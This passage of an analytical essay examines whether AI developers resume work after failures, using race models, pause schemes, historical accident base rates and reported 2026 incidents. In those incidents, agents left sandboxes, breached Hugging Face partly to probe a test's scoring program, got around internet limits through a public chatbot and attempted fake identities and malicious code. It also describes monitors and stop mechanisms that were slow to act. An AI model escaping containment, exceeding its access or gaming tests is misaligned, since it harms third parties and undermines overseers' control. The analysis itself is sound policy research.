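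All these remedies assume the actors share a goal. A company that expects to profit from building has less reason to care that its competitors think building is a bad idea. The rule of deferring to the group also has critics. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that history does not clearly support the rule.

### Racing to the Precipice

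Competition can also affect how carefully developers rebuild. The best-known model of this is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

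A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for *enmity*. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model is solved by finding a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

The simplest case has n teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to the team than letting an equally careful rival win, so the gain is εse/μ. The cost is ε/n, because the extra danger matters only if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. Gain and cost balance at

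s = μ ÷ (en)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. Other formulas in the paper cover teams that know their own capability and teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2 and the highest enmity, e = 1, they give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
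| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because each one has to give up more safety to have a chance of winning. But more teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and if skill matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams give up safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Reducing enmity always lowers the risk. If the five teams in the table's first row were half as hostile, their risk would fall from 60% to 20%.

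Information does harm in a less intuitive way. A team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has reason to drop precautions. The 2013 paper suggested that AI researchers were close to the ignorant case, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers today can follow their positions on public rankings, so they are probably closer to the bottom row. If an investigation revealed how far a failed developer had got, its rivals would know even more.

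The model assumes that every team builds, so it cannot predict whether anyone would choose to stop. It estimates only the chance that a rebuilt system fails. Removing one of the five ignorant teams would reduce that chance from 60% to 50%, which is an argument for closing a failed project even if others continue. The model also ends with the first disaster, so it leaves out anything the survivors might learn.

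### Coordinated pausing

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to abandon the equilibrium when it is especially dangerous. Alaga and Schuett describe how such an agreement might work for frontier AI developers. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside experts test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to create biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, along with any similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already on the market and stops publishing related research.
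3. The other developers learn of the result and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer secures the model against theft, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, perhaps with outside help.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Developers commit to the pause before anyone knows whose model will fail, so stopping no longer has to mean falling behind. A test result triggers the pause, so it could begin before anybody gets hurt. But the proposal doesn't specify exactly what counts as failing or which models are similar enough to be covered. It also provides no way to recall open-weight models, so participants are asked not to publish the weights of frontier models.

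The pausing scheme could rely on public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor or a legal requirement. Alaga and Schuett think a law should eventually require pauses, but they consider the shared auditor especially promising in the meantime. The auditor would be an outside organisation that tests every participating developer's models, tells the other developers when a model fails and decides when work can resume.

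A shared auditor might also ease the antitrust problem. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade, and US courts might not accept public benefit as a defence. Developers could try to stay within the law by making separate commitments and letting the auditor pass on the warnings, so that they never discuss pausing with one another. They would also have to avoid retaliating against companies that refused to join. Alaga and Schuett do not claim to have settled the legal question, and suggest that governments could grant an exemption.

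Verification is harder still, because an auditor has to know that the model it tested is the one the company is selling. OpenAI's documentation shows that outside testers examined a different version of GPT-4 from the one it released. An auditor could compare the tested and released models' answers to secret questions, or the company that supplies the computing power could check a digital fingerprint of the weights. Either check would have to be repeated, because developers keep updating models after release. Developers might also train a model to pass the tests without making it safe, or trigger a false alarm to delay their competitors.

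The amount of verification a pause needs depends on which game the developers are playing. In the stag hunt with a loss of 1,200, each developer needs to be only about 68% sure that the other has stopped. In the prisoner's dilemma with a loss of 300, a developer that secretly breaks the pause gains 70. To deter it, a penalty would have to exceed 70, or 140 if cheats had an even chance of escaping detection. Alaga and Schuett warn that a court often cannot force a company to keep its promise, only to pay for breaking it, so a rich developer might treat the penalty as a business expense. They suggest tying penalties to revenue.

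The scheme also does nothing about developers that stay outside it. Alaga and Schuett thought in 2023 that a pause by American companies would not let Chinese ones catch up, partly because Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier language models. That reason is weaker now, because by late 2026 several Chinese developers were releasing models only months behind the American leaders. A pause of a few months could now erase most of the American lead, unless the Chinese developers joined it.

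## Were other technologies rebuilt after their disasters?

Game theory can explain why a developer might build again after a failure, but estimating how often people in that position do so requires a *base rate*, the frequency of an outcome in a set of comparable past cases. The estimate depends heavily on which set of cases, or *reference class*, is chosen. AI has had no disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, so the comparisons have to come from reactors, aircraft, rockets and laboratories.

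Cappelen and colleagues write that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and that nuclear accidents made it significantly harder to build reactors. They add that nobody has built a US nuclear plant from scratch since the meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. These familiar claims are partly right, but they look weaker once we check what was happening before the accidents and in other countries.

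### American reactors before and after 1979

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open in Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. According to *What Did We Learn From Three Mile Island?* (Adams, 2014), cooling water leaked for 2 hours and 20 minutes before anyone noticed. Part of the reactor core melted. Little radiation escaped, and there were no public health effects.

Before the accident, about 60% of Americans favoured building more nuclear plants and 30% were against. Immediately afterwards, each side had about 45%. Support recovered for a few months and then fell again. By 1984, nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed expanding nuclear power, according to an article in Just Security.

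Orders for reactors follow a different timetable. These figures come from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, a US government compilation.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 |

Annual reactor orders fell by 95% between 1973 and 1978, before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. From 1975 to 1978, utilities ordered 13 reactors and cancelled 37. Of the 124 cancellations up to 2003, 53 (about 43%) came before 1979. *Three Mile Island* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013) gives a similar share, 40%, for 1960 to 2010.

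An earlier essay by the same two researchers, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011), sets out the causes in more detail. Electricity demand grew by about 7% a year until the 1973 oil shock, then by around 3%. Utilities normally want 15 to 20% more capacity than peak demand requires, and by 1975 they had 35% more. Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, which is ruinous for a project that earns nothing for a decade. A 1978 law also opened electricity generation to competition, so investors rather than customers began to bear cost overruns.

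Reactors were also getting more expensive. In *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, a Caltech report from January 1978, Montgomery and Quirk found that the reported cost of a new reactor rose from about $150 per kilowatt around 1970 to $560 in 1976. General prices rose by 67% between 1968 and 1976. The comparison exaggerates the increase because manufacturers built many early reactors at a loss under fixed-price contracts, but even without the early years, costs rose far faster than inflation.

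The Caltech report attributes most of the cost growth after 1970 to environmental reviews, stricter safety standards and other changes that objectors had won in the licensing process. Worries about safety therefore contributed to the "economic" decline long before the accident. The report also leaves open whether the slump in orders was permanent or a pause before another wave of buying. If a revival was possible, the accident may have helped to prevent it, even though it didn't cause the slump.

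Poberejsky and Gex (2024) attribute much more to the accident, arguing that it halted the growth of the US reactor fleet and held back research. They start from a national goal of 1,000 plants by 2000, which is a poor guide to what would have happened without the accident, because utilities had ordered only 259 reactors by the end of 1978 and had already cancelled 53 of them. Koomey and Hultman's account fits these figures better, though they accept that new safety rules raised costs and delayed some reactors already under construction.

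Another large reactor started up in the United States within about a year of the accident. The number of working reactors in the country grew from 69 at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990, because utilities finished many of those they had already started building.

### Vogtle, and the reactor next door

Cappelen and colleagues' claim that nobody has built a US nuclear plant from scratch since 1979 is out of date. They rely on a source from 2019, when Units 3 and 4 at Georgia Power's Vogtle plant were still under construction. Unit 3 entered commercial operation in July 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *Commercial operation marks completion of Vogtle expansion*. Unit 4 followed in April 2024. Axios' *Plant Vogtle nuclear reactor starts commercial operations* (2024) describes them as the first American reactors built from scratch in more than 30 years, and notes that they were years late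 and billions of dollars over budget. The claim holds only if "plant" means a whole new site, since Vogtle already had two reactors.

Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee started up in 2016, but it is not a counterexample because its construction permit dates from 1973, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Energy* notes.

The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* reports no construction starts between 1977 and 2013, so the next new project still came 34 years after the accident. The association, which represents the industry, gives cheaper gas and earlier construction delays as the main reasons. The government never banned new reactors during that time, but companies mostly decided that building them wasn't worth the money. At the end of 2010 the government's regulator was reviewing 14 applications, and only Vogtle's led to working reactors.

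Three Mile Island's owner restarted the undamaged Unit 1 much sooner, in 1985, and it supplied electricity until September 2019 (Physics Today). In 2024 its present owner, Constellation, announced a second restart under the name Crane Clean Energy Center, after signing a 20-year contract to sell the electricity to Microsoft (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, *Crane Clean Energy Center (CCEC)*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded in September 2026 that restarting would have no significant environmental impact (World Nuclear News, *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart*, 2026). Constellation and the regulator expected the remaining approvals around May 2027. In *Nuclear Plant Restarts Show What Government Can Do With a Clear Mandate*, Larson (2026) counts three closed American plants that are returning to service.

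A July 2026 public meeting about the restart suggests how memories of an accident fade. WPSU's *Three Mile Island reactor restart progresses through environmental review, public comments* (2026) reports that everyone who spoke against the restart was older, and that most of them mentioned having lived through the 1979 accident. Supporters included a nuclear engineering student. Only about 30 members of the public took part, so this is an anecdote, but it is consistent with the idea that restraint depends on people who remember why they wanted it.

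### The same accidents in other countries

According to statistical research reported by Just Security, Three Mile Island was associated with a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide, and countries were more than 90% less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl than before it. These figures don't establish that the accidents caused the declines, because other things changed in the same years. Koomey and Hultman point out that France, Germany and Britain had rising costs and delays without a comparable accident of their own.

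Governments also reacted differently to the same events, which averages don't show. After the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and by 1990 the country had closed its last reactor. Germany took longer. Germans had argued about nuclear power for decades, and their government passed a phase-out law in 2002 but extended the reactors' lives in 2010. The disaster at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, which a tsunami wrecked in March 2011, settled the argument in favor of a phase-out, and Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023.

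Sweden's plan to end nuclear power weakened over time. In 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island accident, Swedes voted in a referendum whose options all involved an eventual phase-out, and parliament set a deadline of 2010. Sweden closed half of its twelve reactors over the following decades, but in 2010 parliament voted to allow replacements for the rest.

The Soviet Union restarted the first of Chernobyl's three surviving reactors within six months of the explosion, and Ukraine ran the last of them until December 2000. The site's operators kept the reactors running because they needed the electricity.

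Japan had 54 reactors before Fukushima. By 2012 it had taken all of them offline, and apart from a brief exception they stayed off until August 2015, when the first restarted under stricter rules. Fourteen had restarted by the end of 2024. In January 2026 Tokyo Electric, which owns Fukushima Daiichi, restarted a reactor at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. Just Security writes that the Japanese government halted all plans for new reactors, but Kansai Electric said in July 2025 that it would resume surveys for a possible new one.

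Other countries expanded nuclear power. France kept building reactors through the 1980s and 1990s. China suspended approvals for about a year and a half after Fukushima, but still went from 13 working reactors in early 2011 to more than 55 by 2025. The United Arab Emirates began building its first nuclear plant in 2012.

No nuclear accident has ended nuclear power worldwide. Some countries gave it up, but they relied partly on neighbours that kept it. Italy, for example, imports electricity from France, where most electricity is nuclear.

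### Airships

The Hindenburg, a German passenger airship filled with hydrogen, caught fire while landing in New Jersey on 6 May 1937, and 36 people died. Britain had given up on large airships after its R101 crashed in 1930, but Germany carried on and built the Hindenburg.

Nobody resumed the ocean airship service after 1937, though people could still build the airships. Germany completed a sister ship, which flew in 1938 without paying passengers. Helium, which does not burn, would have made it much safer, but the United States controlled almost the entire supply and refused to sell. Germany scrapped the ship in 1940.

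Aeroplanes were taking over in any case. Pan American was carrying passengers across the Pacific by flying boat in 1936 and across the Atlantic in 1939. The fire probably ended the passenger airship business only a few years before aeroplanes would have. Airships survived in uses that aeroplanes could not easily take over, contrary to Cappelen and colleagues' claim that the fire ended the technology. During the Second World War, the US Navy operated more than a hundred blimps (smaller airships without a rigid frame), mainly to look for submarines.

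### Apollo 1 and the Boeing 737 MAX

A fire during a launch rehearsal on 27 January 1967 killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. NASA, the US space agency, flew its next crew 21 months later, in October 1968, and landed people on the Moon in July 1969. The Soviet Union, its rival in the race to the Moon, lost a cosmonaut in April 1967 and also resumed crewed flights in October 1968. Both countries paused crewed flights to investigate, but neither left the race because of the deaths.

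*Will there be warning shots?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, counts 15 successes in the 16 missions after the Apollo fire and attributes this record to how well the engineers understood their machine. They could trace the fire to probable causes, including worn wiring near a leaking coolant line and a pure oxygen atmosphere. But a successful return to flight does not rule out another disaster. NASA resumed space shuttle flights 32 months after losing Challenger and its crew in 1986, and lost Columbia in 2003.

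Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Regulators let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash and grounded it worldwide after the second. In both crashes, software that Boeing had added to the flight controls pushed the nose down when a sensor gave a false reading. The US regulator cleared a corrected version in November 2020, 20 months after the grounding, and Chinese airlines put the aircraft back into service in January 2023. Boeing could describe the fault and demonstrate a fix, and its customers had thousands of aircraft on order.

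### Dangerous viruses and edited embryos

The *gain-of-function* research that alarms people makes a pathogen more infectious or deadly in order to study it. In October 2014, after several accidents with dangerous microbes in government laboratories, the US government paused new funding for such work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. In December 2017 it replaced the pause with a review of risky proposals. The pause covered federal money, so laboratories abroad and those with other funding could continue.

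Even after COVID-19, the research was continuing largely unfettered around the world in August 2025, according to the companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scientists still disagree about whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident, but the mere possibility was a much bigger warning than anything in 2014. The companion argues for a halt to frontier AI development and uses the case as evidence that societies handle warnings badly, which is a reason to emphasise the inaction. It does acknowledge that the US government seemed inclined to stop funding the work. In May 2025, President Trump had signed an order that cut off federal funding for dangerous experiments in certain countries and suspended it in the US until officials wrote a new policy.

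Heritable genome editing is a better example of restraint. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. A third child was born from the same project, but by the end of 2025 nobody had publicly confirmed a birth from any other project.

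This restraint is impressive, since the tools are cheap and a clinic could use them in secret, as He Jiankui did. But the temptation to edit embryos is also weak, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose one without it. By 2025 American start-ups had raised money to study embryo editing, which may make the restraint harder to maintain.

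### How often did somebody carry on?

The table sets the cases side by side.

| What failed | What stopped | Who carried on | How long the stop lasted | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | New US reactor projects, already in decline | US utilities with unfinished reactors; France | 34 years | Coal, later gas |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Italian nuclear power; the wrecked reactor | The Soviet Union, at the same site; France | Under 6 months on site; still in force in Italy in 2025 | Fossil fuels, imported electricity |
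| Fukushima, 2011 | Japanese reactors; German nuclear power | China, France, others | About 4 years in Japan; no return in Germany | Imported fuel, coal, renewables |
| Hindenburg, 1937 | Passenger airships on ocean routes | The US Navy, with blimps | Never resumed | Aeroplanes |
| Apollo 1, 1967 | Crewed Apollo flights | The Soviet Union, until its own accident | 21 months | None |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | All passenger flights of the type | Makers of other airliners | 20 months in the US | Other airliners |
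| US laboratory accidents, 2014 | New federal money for gain-of-function work | Laboratories with other funding | 38 months | Safer experiments, in part |
| Edited babies, 2018 | Implanting edited embryos | Nobody confirmed | 7 years by late 2025 | Embryo testing |

In six of the eight cases, someone in the world was using a comparable system for the same purpose within ten years of the failure. These were the three nuclear accidents, Apollo, the 737 MAX and gain-of-function research. The exceptions were passenger airships and edited embryos. By this test, the simplest one, the base rate is 75%.

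Small changes in what counts move the result a long way.

| What counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Anyone carries on within ten years, all eight cases | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Leaving out genome editing, whose ten years end in 2028 | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| Counting nuclear power once instead of three times | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Only airliner types that regulators grounded (DC-10, Concorde, Boeing 787, 737 MAX) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
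| The country where the accident happened orders a new reactor within ten years (US, Japan) | 0 of 2 (0%) |

The zero in the last row and the three nuclear successes in the first describe the same technology but measure different things. P(rebuilding), as defined for AI, covers any developer anywhere, so the first row is closer to what we need. Someone who looks only at the United States and Japan, and overlooks China, will conclude that accidents stop technologies.

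Even the 75% is very uncertain. If these eight cases were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 35% to 97%. But they are not random, since people remember them for being dramatic or because something changed afterwards.

### Why some stops last

Whether a substitute was available explains more of the pattern than anything else in the table. Ocean travellers could take an aeroplane, and most couples who might have wanted edited embryos could use testing. American utilities could use coal and gas, while France had little of either and kept building reactors. NASA had no other way to reach the Moon. The 737 MAX is an exception. It returned to service even though airlines could buy other aircraft, because replacing thousands of orders would have taken years and fixing the software was quicker.

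When a technology has few producers, a stop is easier to impose but doesn't seem to last longer than its supporters want it to. One company built the German airships and one country controlled the helium, so a single refusal was enough to deny the airships a safer gas. One company also makes the 737 MAX, but regulators let the plane fly again within two years of grounding it.

Visible facilities matter for similar reasons. Nobody can build a large reactor in secret, so Germany and Italy could be sure that their own companies were complying. But visibility isn't essential. Embryo editing is easy to hide, yet it is the one case in which nobody is known to have continued. Weak demand probably prevents it more effectively than inspections could.

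Military and commercial value make rebuilding more likely. Blimps survived because they could find submarines, and the Moon race survived because two governments wanted to win it. Microsoft's contract is reviving a reactor that its owner closed in 2019, when gas was cheap. Low demand can halt a technology, as fear can, and when low demand is the reason, a new customer can revive it.

These four explanations are plausible, but eight cases are too few to tell which ones matter. Airships, for example, had a good substitute, few producers, visible facilities and little remaining commercial value, so nobody can tell from that case which of these factors made the difference.

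### Applying the record to AI

Relying on famous cases biases the sample in both directions. The Hindenburg is famous partly because passenger airships vanished after it, while few people remember the many failures that engineers fixed before carrying on. This makes lasting stops look more common than they are. But inventors who quietly gave up after an accident are forgotten too, which makes stops look rarer. Cappelen and colleagues add ongoing harms, which lists of disasters usually leave out. Cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution kills about seven million, yet there is no general ban on the machines responsible. Including such harms would raise the share of cases in which people carried on with a technology.

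A deeper difference is that reactors had been getting more expensive for years before Three Mile Island in 1979, and their customers were already leaving. With AI, the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling quickly. If a disaster hit the AI industry while its costs were falling and demand was growing, the industry would look more like nuclear power in 1973, the record year for reactor orders, than in 1979. Nobody knows how the American nuclear industry would have responded to a meltdown in 1973.

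An AI model is also far easier to copy than a reactor, which takes years to build, needs a licence and stays where it is. Anyone with a model's weights can copy them like any other file. Training a new frontier model is more visible than copying one, because it takes a large data centre. The few suppliers of AI chips could withhold them, as helium was withheld from Germany's airships. But airship travel was already in decline when Germany needed helium, while buyers of AI chips are competing to get more of them.

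AI also differs from other technologies in what counts as a substitute. Replacing a withdrawn model with an equally capable rival does nothing to prevent a similar failure. Human workers and older software can replace powerful AI for many purposes, but they will become less adequate if dependence on AI grows.

A long halt in AI would also be hard to sustain because rivals could catch up quickly. The halts after the Apollo 1 fire and the 737 MAX crashes lasted 21 and 20 months. In 2026, open-weight models were measured at three to eight months behind the best closed models. If one AI developer halted for 20 months, its rivals would have time to match the withdrawn system and move well past it. Aviation regulators prevented this only in a limited sense, since they grounded one faulty design worldwide while Airbus kept selling its own planes.

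A major AI failure could lead to more restraint than these accidents did if it threatened people everywhere. None of the accidents did, and most governments could treat them as another country's problem. No case in the table closely matches a failure that frightened the American and Chinese governments equally. The historical cases don't rule out both governments agreeing to stop building such systems after a failure like that, but they give little help in estimating how likely an agreement would be.

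The record is more informative for smaller failures. A starting estimate of 75 to 86% that somebody continues with the technology within ten years seems fair. Falling costs, strong demand and the number of capable developers are reasons to raise that estimate for AI, and around 90% is defensible. Eight cases are too few to support 99%, particularly since in two of them nobody continued within ten years.

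## What did AI developers do after the incidents of 2026?

The historical cases suggest a 75 to 86% chance that somebody carries on with a technology after a disaster, but none of them involved AI. Several incidents at AI companies in 2026 provide a small direct test, though all fell far short of catastrophe. Typically, AI agents being tested got into computer systems they had no permission to enter, and the companies contained the damage. These incidents can show how developers behave after a scare when their rivals are close behind, but not how anyone would behave after thousands of deaths.

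### The July intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The agents were supposed to stay inside a *sandbox*, a computing environment cut off from the outside world. OpenAI said they instead communicated through unauthorised channels, reached the internet and entered other companies' systems. It attributed the incident mainly to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards.

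Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and reported it to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were behind it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part.

OpenAI then asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what the agents had done. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

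OpenAI asked for this outside investigation to cover only events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But the technical report that OpenAI published the same day traces the trouble back to May, when agents began using a shared internal system to message one another. In early July, they caused an outage of that system. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several such warning signs and failed to act on them. The investigation therefore left out most of the period in which OpenAI could have prevented the intrusion.

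The intrusion counts as a warning shot but is harder to call a major failure, because the model mainly responsible had never been on sale and there was no product to withdraw. The May messages and the July outage were smaller warnings, and OpenAI kept testing after both.

### Two weeks in August

OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. Its next flagship model, Astra, had played no part in the July intrusion, but on 7 August the company announced that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in its rules for dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of hacking risks.

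On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for the latest models it meant to release. The two-week pause was already over by then. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

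During the pause, OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly and expanded its monitoring. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, software monitors what agents do and as much of their reasoning as it can see, and is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert suggests that an agent has broken through a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company also moved resources into safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), and began rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

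OpenAI said all this came at great cost. The only public figure is an estimate for the investigation's computing power, which experts told Fortune had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is trivial for a company that was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The delay to its research probably cost far more, but OpenAI gave no figure for it.

OpenAI said it would restart the large run only after smaller experiments produced more evidence of *alignment*, meaning that the models pursue the goals their developers intend. This condition, quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, included no test score or deadline and left the judgement to OpenAI. The company restarted the run on 28 August, ten days after the announcement and 46 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*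 (2026) states that new safety and security requirements were in place by then and that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

The large run was for future versions of Astra, so OpenAI was already working on the next system before it released the current one. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. It judged the new safeguards good enough for release, with access to the strongest hacking abilities limited to a small group of testers. AFP reported that the rollout of GPT-6 Astra began on 3 September, 52 days after the attack. The model had much stronger hacking skills than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in July.

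### Eleven days in September

On 20 September another unreleased OpenAI model got around the limits on its internet access during training. Its task was to identify the author of a blog post. When its search tool returned nothing useful, it found a gap in the restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026).

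Monitoring introduced after July flagged the behaviour in less than 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it soon afterwards. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it kept going. Staff were confused about whether they should stop it, and somebody shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. If this was a top-priority alert, staff took about five times as long as the August procedure allowed.

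Although asking a chatbot about a blog post does little harm, OpenAI responded much more broadly this time, pausing all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any other use of them that involved tools. The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) reported the pause on 27 September, amid growing reports of agents going rogue. The Associated Press linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites, whereas OpenAI's report linked it to the events of 20 September.

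Before resuming training, OpenAI used teams of its own agents to attack its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet, and the company fixed the weaknesses. It said it found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit without its monitors noticing. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By late October, the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

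OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed frontier AI training, more than three weeks after doing so, and headlines such as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) appeared the next day. The delay matters if developers are in a stag hunt, where each is willing to stop only if it trusts the others to stop too. A rival that had paused in solidarity in late September could have stayed paused for three weeks without knowing that OpenAI was training again.

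Some of the changes lasted longer than the pause. OpenAI now trains its frontier models on stored web pages, without live internet access. It will keep this rule until its safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not explain what would qualify. Diario TI adds that outside evaluators had not verified all the repairs. OpenAI also built a central stop mechanism, Control Room, which can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Staff still have to decide to give that order, which was part of the problem in September.

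OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model that had used the chatbot. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer abandoning a system because of the system's behavior, although training of other models went ahead.

During the same weeks, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had planned a public release in October. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer than planned for a newer Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's assessment that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first released model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement.

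### Anthropic, Meta and Google

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, and dropped a promise to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The same competitive argument is made for rebuilding after a failure.

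On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. The UK's AI Security Institute separately recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that most of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol.

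Anthropic initially said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Four days later, OpenAI announced its August pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of the companies' usual roles, as both prepared to go public.

But Anthropic did stop some work. In its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reported halting external hacking evaluations and pausing its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. The next day it released Claude Fable 5.1, 9to5Mac reported. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), the company said in November that it had tightened its evaluation rules, partly by temporarily suspending some tests that gave models internet access. At the end of that month, Amodei delayed the next model's early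 training by six weeks.

In February, Anthropic removed the pledge that would have required it to pause, but it still paused several times afterward. None of these pauses was long enough to threaten the company's position, so the change may still matter if a longer pause is needed.

Meta also reported that models had escaped their sandboxes during internal testing, and Engadget includes Google among the companies with recent reports of misbehaving AI. ETV Bharat reported in September that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. But he suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Because four companies had similar trouble, the incidents are hard to blame on one careless developer, and closing any one company would have left the others running systems with the same weaknesses.

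The table compares the main stoppages at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Incident or concern | What stopped | How long | Change or condition before restart | Next release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion at Hugging Face, July | Some OpenAI training of models meant for release | 2 weeks | Stricter isolation and monitoring | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September |
| The intrusion and Astra's hacking skills | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New security requirements, more evidence of alignment | For later versions of Astra |
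| Model in training reaches a chatbot, 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days | Repairs after attacks by OpenAI's own agents | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November |
| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeds its authorisation in tests | Its public release | Permanently | None: a successor replaced it | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November |
| Break-ins during Anthropic's tests, disclosed in July | External hacking evaluations and riskier training | Several weeks for the training | Tighter evaluation rules | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September |
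| Anthropic's worries about safety, November | Early training of its next model | 6 weeks, possibly more | Safety progress that satisfies Amodei | Training planned for January |

### Calls to slow down

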